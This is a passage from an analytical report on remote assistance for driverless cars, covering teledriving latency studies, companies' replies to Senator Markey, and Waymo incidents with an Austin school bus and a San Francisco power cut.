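Remote supervisors also have to cope with latency. On urban roads, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measured a delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds from the car's camera to the remote screen, and 162 to 178 milliseconds for the complete loop. In 170 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 5 metres, but a car closing on it at 10 metres a second gains only 1.7 metres. The supervisor's picture of the gap would therefore be slightly out of date, but this error is small compared with the distance lost during the five seconds a supervisor spends taking over.

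*Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving* reports longer delays in tests with a Toyota Prius on a British 4G network. Commands reached the car in about 32 milliseconds, but video took 563 to 648 milliseconds to come back. The researchers judged that it needed to take less than 250 milliseconds.

People seem to cope with delays near the shorter end of this range. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove a simulated city route with delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds, judging gaps when they turned left and overtook. The longer delay made no statistically significant difference to crashes, completion times or reported workload. Three drives ended in a crash in each of the two 150-millisecond conditions, and none did at 50 milliseconds. With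 so few crashes, this difference could be chance, but the study was too small to show that the longer delay was equally safe.

In one of the 150-millisecond conditions, the screen also showed where the car would be by the time a command took effect. This prediction didn't improve performance overall, and when drivers turned left through a gap, their peak braking was more than twice as hard as with the 50-millisecond delay. Musicant and colleagues suggest that the prediction disappeared while the car was stationary and came back as it pulled out, making the car seem further forward than the driver had intended. A display that helps someone follow a curve may not help them decide whether to enter a gap.

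Longer delays cause clearer problems, though studies disagree about how long a delay must be before they begin. An earlier highway study that Musicant and colleagues summarise found significant deterioration at 250 milliseconds but not at 150. Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people with delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds and found that performance stayed steady up to 300 milliseconds and then declined. The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the difference.

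*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) tested longer delays at the Technical University of Munich. The simulator had a built-in delay of 413 milliseconds, to which the researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds, and they also varied the video quality. The 25 participants made more steering corrections with the longer delay. Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the margin of error ran from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the study couldn't establish whether delay caused more crashes. The paper also reports higher heart rates, but its table shows longer intervals between heartbeats, and both can't be right.

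The Munich experiment is the closest of these to a remote merge because its route left a highway and later rejoined it. But average speeds were only about 23 kilometres an hour, and the results don't separate the merge from the other tasks. Neither this study nor Musicant's reports what happens when someone takes over a moving car seconds before it has to enter a gap, as the MIT proposal requires.

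In practice, remote drivers have had problems that have little to do with delay. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of a remote driver's performance. Some remote drivers had braked late for traffic signs or reacted impatiently to other road users, for example. The interventions were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience. A merge supervisor who covered 750 metres at each merge and handled 36 merges an hour would reach 200 kilometres in a little over seven hours. Companies could reasonably require that much practice in a simulator or with a safety driver on board.

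Long delays can also occur on a network with low average latency. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, concludes that long, variable delays make remote driving nearly impossible. A supervisor can adjust to a steady delay, but not to one that changes halfway through a merge. In the urban tests, short-range roadside radio usually delivered messages faster than 5G, and the researchers recommend using it at critical places, with the mobile network as a backup. Roadside radio would suit freeway ramps well because their locations are fixed, but somebody would have to install and maintain it at each one.

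If the connection fails completely during a merge, the car needs a fallback plan. The simulation of sudden braking shows how dangerous it would be to stop in the lane. Unlike an ordinary remotely driven car, a self-driving car can finish the merge using its own software. The software would have to keep planning while the supervisor drove, so that it could resume control within a fraction of a second. The company would then be relying on the software to complete a difficult merge without help, even though it had called in a human because it didn't trust the software to do so.

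## Remote assistance in today's driverless fleets

The supervisors in the MIT proposal would drive cars through merges at freeway speed. Remote workers can't do this at any of the seven companies that described their operations to the US Senate in early 2026. At six, they answer questions or suggest what the vehicle might do. At the seventh, Tesla, they can drive a car, but at no more than 10 mph.

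Most of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven had replied by the end of March. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Aurora's staff can tell a truck about an unusual road closure, but they can't steer it, brake or accelerate. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, sent the longest reply. Together with Waymo's posts, it gives enough detail to follow a single request for remote assistance.

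### One request from start to finish

Waymo's 2024 post *Fleet response* gives the example of a car approaching road works where an odd pattern of cones could mean that a lane has shifted or that it is closed. The car's software sends remote staff a question about which lane the cones close. According to McNamara, the software may request more context as an extra precaution even when it could confidently go on.

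Waymo's remote staff, called agents, wait in a shared pool, and each request from a car goes to a free agent certified for that type of question, so nobody has been watching that particular car beforehand. The question may be as simple as whether the car is clean, or it may be how to get round an obstacle. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

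Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and working on the problem. McNamara writes that it resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. If it doesn't, the agent may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The software compares the agent's answer with what the sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

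In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a route suggested by a remote agent because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then merges back onto the road at the agent's suggestion. The agent then returns to the pool of agents. If advice can't solve the problem, the car may stay where it is until a roadside crew retrieves it.

The remote agent is in the loop only if the car has stopped and won't move until the agent answers. If the car drives on, the agent is neither in the loop nor on it, because nobody who could interrupt the manoeuvre is watching it.

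### Could an agent approve a merge?

McNamara puts the average time between a request and a reply at "a matter of seconds", which includes sending the data both ways and the agent's time to look at the scene and respond. Waymo's median delay in each direction is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, so a round trip takes roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The agent's own response time makes up most of the rest.

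Even under ideal conditions, waiting for the agent's reply would use up much of a typical gap. The people in van Niekerk's experiment, who were already watching the ramp, took about 1.2 to 2.1 seconds to decide. With the transmission delay, a reply would take about 1.5 to 2.6 seconds. In that time, a freeway car closing at 10 metres a second would close 15 to 26 metres of the 50-metre rear gap in the earlier example.

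Waymo's agents would usually need longer, because the request has to reach someone who then has to understand an unfamiliar scene. Ten seconds is often quoted as the time a person needs to take over driving. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks that may be enough for someone who is mentally ready on an empty road, but that a person faced with chaos might need 45 seconds or a minute (*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, 2025). Answering one question should be quicker than taking over a car. Still, in ten seconds a car on a ramp at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres, the full length of the acceleration lane in the Norwegian simulator, and the freeway car gains 100 metres on it.

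If Waymo let the software merge whenever it found a suitable gap, without waiting for an answer, the agent's approval wouldn't be a safeguard, because the software would make the quickest and most difficult merges alone. McNamara writes that the company didn't design remote assistance requests to help with real-time collision avoidance, which it leaves to the software.

A remote agent's advice is useful only if it is still correct when it reaches the car. A judgement that a gap is long enough may be wrong after two seconds, but cones that close a lane will probably still be there in a minute. An agent could therefore tell a car that a ramp is closed, or that it should use the next one, well before the car has to look for a gap.

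Motional, which runs its remote centre in Las Vegas, already divides the work in a similar way. Its agents may suggest two successive lane changes to get past a blocked area where passengers are getting in and out. The agent chooses the lane, and the software decides when it is safe to move. Motional says in its letter that most such exchanges happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. This uses human judgement well but leaves gap acceptance entirely to the software.

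An agent can also approve a movement if the car is able to wait. Waymo told California's regulator that its cars may request confirmation that it is safe and appropriate to cross when a traffic signal has lost power, as many did in a San Francisco outage. This request has almost the same form as one to approve a merge, but a car at an intersection can wait at the line until somebody replies.

A car that has stopped on a freeway also has time to wait, though in a much more dangerous place. Waymo has built a tool for this situation that lets a specially trained agent prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. At that speed the car takes about 11 seconds to cover 10 metres, while traffic at 30 metres a second covers more than 330. McNamara wrote in February 2026 that agents had never used the tool outside training. The tool can only move a car out of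 traffic. To rejoin, the car would have to accelerate from rest into a gap of seven seconds or more, and the software would have to choose that gap.

### Staff numbers and delays

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026). This ratio is not comparable to the one supervisor for every 47 cars in the MIT team's cooperative scenario, because an agent who answers a question about cones does not have to steer a car into moving traffic.

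According to the same post, Waymo's weekly total is more than 400,000 rides and four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If they spent all of it on requests, they would have about 1.8 minutes for each ride, or just under 11 seconds for each mile. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer at most about one every three miles.

The true rate is probably well below that limit, because agents need some idle time to answer quickly and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing. However, the limit doesn't apply to requests that the software resolves before an agent spends any time on them. So the published figures rule out constant human help, but they are compatible with anything from frequent help to very little.

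The fleet has grown since then. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes a plan to expand it fivefold by the end of 2027, which implies about 4,000 cars in October 2026. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If Waymo kept only 70, each car would have to take up 85 per cent less of their time. McNamara writes that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile and that he expects this to continue, but he gives no numbers. Waymo doesn't appear to have published newer figures for its number of agents or for latency.

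Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked the companies follow-up questions and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines that report's latency figures with what the companies wrote about their staff.

| Company | The most that remote staff can do | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
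| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 from car to staff, 80 back | Las Vegas |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Propose a path; prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from overseas (medians) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
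| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 at worst | United States |

Markey's office considers the variation in latency between companies a danger in itself, because each company has in effect set its own limit. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance unsafe. McNamara had argued that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, since Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one.

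The difference is only a tenth of a second each way, in an exchange that takes seconds. That would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but it hardly matters to someone reading a road sign for a stationary car, provided that the software checks whether the scene has changed before acting.

A better question about the overseas centres is whether their agents know American roads well enough. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them on local road rules, retrains every agent every six months and reserves its most complex work for staff in the United States. But agents have to interpret signs, cones and signals, and knowledge of local rules is most useful for that task. Markey's office reasonably asks why these agents don't have to pass an American driving test.

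### When no answer comes

Aurora requires that a truck's safety not depend on getting a reply. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro likewise say their vehicles come to a safe stop if they lose their connection.

Markey's office interprets these fallbacks as evidence that the vehicles depend on people. That is only partly fair, because a truck that can always pull over safely needs a person to finish its journey on time, but not to avoid a crash. The report's more serious objection is that the companies assume the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help. This is fairly easy on a road with a wide shoulder, but a short ramp that ends at a wall may have nowhere to stop. A company could avoid this problem by having the vehicle send its question before it enters the ramp and stay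 off the freeway if no answer comes.

Zoox also tries to prevent missed requests. According to its letter, the company tracks how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These measures should help when requests rise gradually, but less when they surge suddenly, because the cars are already on the road with passengers inside.

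### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, and its remote staff have more control than those at the other companies. They can send advice, change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they may take control only at 2 mph or less and then drive at no more than 10 mph, but elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary first.

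These limits make remote driving useless for a freeway merge. A car at 10 mph moves at about 4.5 metres a second, so traffic approaching from behind at 30 metres a second would close a 100-metre gap in about four seconds. Tesla presents the function as a way to move a stranded car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services, and it makes sense for that purpose.

Tesla has reported three low-speed crashes under remote control, which Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes from federal filings. In July 2025 a remote operator took over a car that wouldn't move forward, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. That May, in Houston, an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road drove it into a hidden tree stump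 at 2 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two crashes, so someone in the car could presumably have braked.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is because companies file these reports only about crashes. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many times its staff have driven cars remotely without hitting anything, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The incidents do show that remote driving isn't easy even at low speed. The remote drivers hit a fence, a barricade and a stump, all stationary, whereas a driver merging onto a freeway has to judge moving cars.

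### How often people step in

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help. May Mobility argues that the rate changes quickly as the technology improves, and that comparisons could mislead because companies have no standard way to measure it. Nuro cites security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret, and McNamara also argues that a raw count of requests would reveal little about the software, because the software resolves most requests without an answer.

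McNamara is right about the raw count. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude requests that resolve themselves, and Waymo withheld it too. May Mobility's objection is a good reason for regulators to define a standard measure, but it doesn't justify keeping the numbers secret indefinitely, especially when companies use other safety statistics to promote their cars.

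Motional came closest to giving a figure. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after it had improved its cars' ability to change lanes and steer round things, the share was about 6 per cent. Human help may have fallen a lot overall, but confirming that would require the number of interactions per mile. Suppose there were 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten had stayed at ten, the total over the same distance in 2026 would be fewer than 11. If the total had stayed at 100, the other kinds of request would have risen from 10 to 94.

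### Whether advice counts as driving

The companies insist that their remote staff don't drive, and standard definitions support them. Susanna Gallun, interviewed in Yoshida's *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, explains that SAE International distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, who don't perform the driving task. Under European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, quoted by the French government transport directorate DGITM (2024), a remote intervention operator likewise "shall not drive" and the automated system must keep driving.

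British definitions are stricter about supervision. BSI (2023), the British standards body, classes someone who watches the road to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention as driving remotely, even before they touch a control. A supervisor who watched merges and was ready to brake would therefore count as a driver. Waymo's agents don't monitor cars this way, so their work is closer to what BSI calls remote assistance, which supports the journey without any urgent safety role.

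The companies also cite how the work is done as evidence that the remote agent is not the driver. An agent has no brake pedal, sees the car only after it has sent a request, and may return to the pool within seconds. If the agent were the driver, the car would have no driver for most of its journey. The software is present throughout and can reject the agent's advice. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares this to phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant listens to the friend but remains responsible for the answer.

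In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's programme. It visited a remote centre and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry guide, described in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's agents do what the company says. It helps less in settling the dispute over what to call them, because a consortium of companies wrote the guide, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions.

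Koopman rejects the distinction between advising and driving when the advice makes a car move. In a San Francisco incident he describes, a remote assistant told a Waymo that a traffic light was green when it was red. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. The person who decides to enter an intersection on a red light is ordinarily the driver. Koopman argues that anyone whose input directly causes a mishap was driving, whatever the company calls the job.

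Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that a remote agent's answer is only one additional input to the software. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades. He suggests that a Waymo might be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then return to Level 4.

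That last suggestion doesn't fit the work very well. A Level 2 driver has to watch the whole road, while a Waymo agent answers one question and can't brake. Calling the agent a Level 2 driver would give them a duty they can't carry out. The comparison with the pedal is more persuasive, but it leaves out the software's ability to reject advice, which is central to the companies' argument.

The companies' claim that their cars reject dangerous advice is much more convincing for proposed paths than for facts the car couldn't establish by itself. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can wait. But if an agent misidentifies the colour of a light that the software couldn't read, the software has little basis for rejecting the answer. It may still brake for a crossing car, but only after acting on the mistake. Markey's office makes a similar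 point with a case from Austin, where a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

Who is responsible matters more here than what the job is called. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman accuses companies of using the language of assistance to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. In his talk *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), he takes up the comparison with phoning a friend on a quiz show. He argues that a person who phones a friend can be held to account for the final answer, but a machine can't. He would hold both the assistant and the employer accountable, but only to the extent that they could have avoided the harm.

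The limit in that proposal matters because a remote agent could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Rafaela Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear duty to watch the road and several seconds in which she could have acted. An agent in a call centre may see a few seconds of video and a yes-or-no question, while being timed on their reply. If the answer is wrong, an investigator would need records, all controlled by the company, of what the video showed, why the software requested input and whether it could have checked the reply.

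## When remote help failed in Austin and San Francisco

Remote assistance can fail because an agent gives a wrong answer or because no agent is free to answer. Waymo had both problems within a month. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send more questions than its agents could handle. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an agent's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus that was picking up students. In both cities the cars waited for a reply, so the agents didn't have to judge a gap before it closed, as they usually would have to at a merge.

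### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the events, which investigators reconstructed partly from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no median, and Texas law required drivers going either way to stop.

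An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the vehicle behind it then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

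The software had therefore made the right decision before any human took part. If nobody had replied, the car might have waited until the bus left, or it might have made the wrong decision by itself. The other five vehicles that passed the bus presumably had human drivers, so the mistake was not unusual. The last of those drivers may have taken the Waymo's departure as a sign that they could go.

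The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include what the agent saw, how long the reply took or why it was wrong. Waymo's agents normally see live video from the car's cameras and can rewind it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether this agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection is likely to explain the wrong reply. The agent was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas agents lack American licences. The video would have had to be many seconds old to show the bus before it put out its stop arms, and Waymo's typical delay within the United States is about 150 milliseconds.

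Other drivers may have misled the agent. Four vehicles had gone past by the time the reply came, and someone who saw them could have inferred that the bus wasn't loading. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active, and the software couldn't tell which the agent meant. If it had asked about the bus and the signals separately, it could have caught a wrong answer about the bus more easily by comparing the answer with the vehicle's shape and colour.

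### Why the software didn't overrule the agent

Five weeks after the event, McNamara wrote in Waymo's letter to Markey that Waymo designs its software to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe" and checks this in every release. In the replies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, Zoox promised more broadly that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office sees the Austin event as a reason to doubt such assurances.

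The event is strong evidence against the broader promise, although it involved a different company. It doesn't contradict McNamara's narrower statement, because the agent never suggested a path. As with the misread traffic light in San Francisco, the software requested a fact it couldn't determine confidently itself, so it had little to check the agent's reply against.

Some simple probability shows how difficult it is to overrule the agent. Let p be the probability, in the software's estimate, that the bus's signals are active when it sends the question. Let r be the proportion of questions that agents answer correctly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

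p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If p is 0.5 and r is 0.99, the result is 0.01, so the reply has moved the software from even odds to a 99 per cent probability that the signals are off. For the software to still conclude that they are probably active, p would have to be greater than r, which here means above 99 per cent before it asked. It would then have had little reason to ask. So a car is least able to reject a wrong answer when it most needs help. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs replies, and the software may not use explicit probabilities, but any system that gives its agents' answers enough weight to make consulting them useful has the same problem.

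Even so, a 1 per cent chance that children are boarding may be too high for the car to go. Suppose that passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then go only if the probability of active signals is below about 1 in 1,000. One "No" from an agent who is right 99 per cent of the time isn't enough, but a second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would reduce the probability to about 1 in 10,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people watching the same unclear video may make the same mistake.

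A designer could therefore accept "wait" from one agent and require stronger evidence for "go". This is reasonable at a school bus, where waiting does little harm and the bus will soon drive away. It is harder to apply on a ramp, where a car that waits loses road and speed. The software can check an agent's opinion of a gap, and can override an approval if the radar shows another car 20 metres back and closing. But an agent adds little if the software can already measure everything that matters. A merging car would need advice about facts the software can't easily check, such as whether the lane ahead is closed.

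### How the January event differed from the recall

A month before the January event, Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past school buses. Those incidents and the one in January had different causes, though they would look much the same on video from the bus. In each, a car stops or slows down, then passes while the stop arms are out.

Waymo explained the earlier fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars try to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September 2025 the company widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. In the first known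 case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past it.

Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. This explanation does not involve remote agents. Engineers could fix the software once for every car, but no update can make an agent answer correctly. Waymo can change the question, the training, or what its cars do with the reply. It also suspends the certification of agents who make mistakes until they have had more training. This may improve one agent's work, but the others will still face the same ambiguous question.

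Waymo cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five more incidents in Austin in November, while CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four between the update and late January. The figures may differ because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

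The Austin district asked Waymo to stop running its cars in the mornings and afternoons when school buses are out, but Waymo refused. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools in Atlanta, which had recorded nine passings since May 2025, made a similar request. This remedy would work whether software or an agent causes the mistake, and the people deciding on it have time to consider the evidence. But it would also take the cars off the road at busy times of day.

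Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around the district's buses. Waymo may well be right, but these totals can't show it, because human drivers in Austin meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter.

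With so many encounters, even a small error rate produces repeated errors. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 5,000 school buses a week and ask an agent about one in ten of them. If agents wrongly clear a car to proceed in one case in 1,000, that will happen about once every two weeks. Koopman argues for assessing whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. For school buses, the assessment would have to cover how often the software asks, how often agents are wrong and how often the software catches their errors.

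In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that Waymo had received no citations since March. NHTSA also plans to determine what caused the later incidents. If agents gave wrong answers in several of them, as happened on 12 January, the software fix may have worked even though the cars kept passing school buses. The NTSB expected its own inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, so its findings are due in early 2027.

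### The power cut in San Francisco

The San Francisco failure began with a fire at an electrical substation. The fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a remote agent to confirm that it should go, and waits for an answer.

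Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars. Some signals had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to send cars back to its depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for replies. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or send them back to its depots. Fortune reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve round them.

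Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 stoppages, almost two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't continue without outside help. It had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo didn't say. At two minutes or more each, they lasted at least 53 hours in total, and the actual figure could be several times that.

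More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at most 63, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. A car that waited ten minutes for an agent's confirmation and then crossed would count as having driven on by itself, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the cars coped without human help.

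Three days after the power cut, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If all 1,593 long stops had been at those signals, there would have been about 23 stops for every 100 crossings. The actual proportion must have been lower, because some of the stops had other causes, such as a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. But the proportion was probably higher in the evening than over the whole day, since the cars had little trouble before 5 p.m.

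Waymo at first claimed that its data on stoppages was confidential, then released the total for this event. It also told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to cover. That is hard to accept, because emergency workers had to move two of the cars themselves, and the stoppages resulted from a design that depended on prompt answers from a limited number of people. A regulator could reasonably require a company to show how its fleet would behave if those answers were late.

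### Why the agents fell behind

The loss formula for merge supervisors assumes that cars need help at different times and that a car whose call goes unanswered carries on without help. In San Francisco, many cars needed help at once, and those still waiting for an answer stayed in the road.

A small model shows how quickly such a queue can build up. Suppose there are N cars in the area, each car drives for D minutes between one request and the next, and agents can answer c requests a minute. When the agents are fully occupied, c cars a minute get an answer and each then drives for D minutes. At any moment, therefore, cD cars are moving and N − cD are waiting. The average wait in minutes is

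W = (N − cD) / c = N/c − D

The table uses invented numbers, with 500 cars in the area and agents who can answer 20 requests a minute.

| Driving time between requests (minutes) | Requests a minute if no car had to wait | Cars waiting | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | Very few | Under 1 |
| 30 | 17 | Few | Under 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 300 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 20 |

If each car normally requests help once an hour, the company has more than twice the staff it needs. When traffic lights go dark and each car requests help every ten minutes, 60 per cent of the fleet is stopped at any moment. The company could prevent this by keeping two and a half times as many agents on duty, but they would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

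The real situation may have been worse than the model, because waiting cars get in the way of others. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone might have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Waymo's agents take the next request from a shared pool, which suits unrelated problems better than a traffic jam. The pool also serves other cities, so a surge in San Francisco could delay replies to cars elsewhere unless Waymo reserves some agents for them.

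### Fewer questions

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests. It says it introduced these requests as a precaution when it began deploying its cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It can now mark a whole region as having lost power, which gives the cars more information about the dark signals they find there. Staff also get an alert when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, so they can respond earlier.

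Marking a region is a sensible use of human judgement. A signal that appears dark to a car may have failed, or the car's cameras may not be detecting it properly. Information that the whole district has lost power makes a failed signal much more likely. One decision by a person can then replace hundreds of replies, and it will probably still be correct when the next car arrives. But each car now crosses with less human checking, on the assumption that the software recognises dark signals and makes the car take its turn safely. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence for that, though agents had confirmed some of them.

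In Austin, by contrast, a second agent's opinion might have prevented the violation. But in the model above, requiring two agents to answer every request would halve c from 20 to 10. If each car requested help every ten minutes, 400 of the 500 cars would be waiting, for an average of 40 minutes. A company can avoid this by requiring a second opinion only on rare questions where a mistake could be very serious. Questions about school buses are good candidates, although they will tend to arrive together on weekday mornings and afternoons.

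Waiting for an answer from a remote worker is the cautious choice for a single car at an intersection where the traffic lights are out, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can obstruct traffic and emergency vehicles. If heavy rain led every car on a ramp to ask for approval to merge, the cars would queue at the end of the ramp, and each would have to merge from a standstill.

### An ambulance in Austin

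Two months after the school bus event, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance that was going to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the car was picking up a passenger nearby when it tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road. Bystanders shouted at it to move. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a video of the scene and scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. It took him about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly another minute to switch off the self-driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

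Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. That is fairly quick for remote assistance, but an ambulance travelling at 30 mph could cover a mile and a half in three minutes. In this case the ambulance found another route, and the police said there were no serious consequences. The remote staff helped the officer take over, but they couldn't drive the car out of the way themselves. Without the officer, the car would have blocked the road until its software found a way out or somebody else came to move it.

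Remote staff are more useful when they have time to respond. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The software had to brake before the impact because no agent could have responded soon enough.

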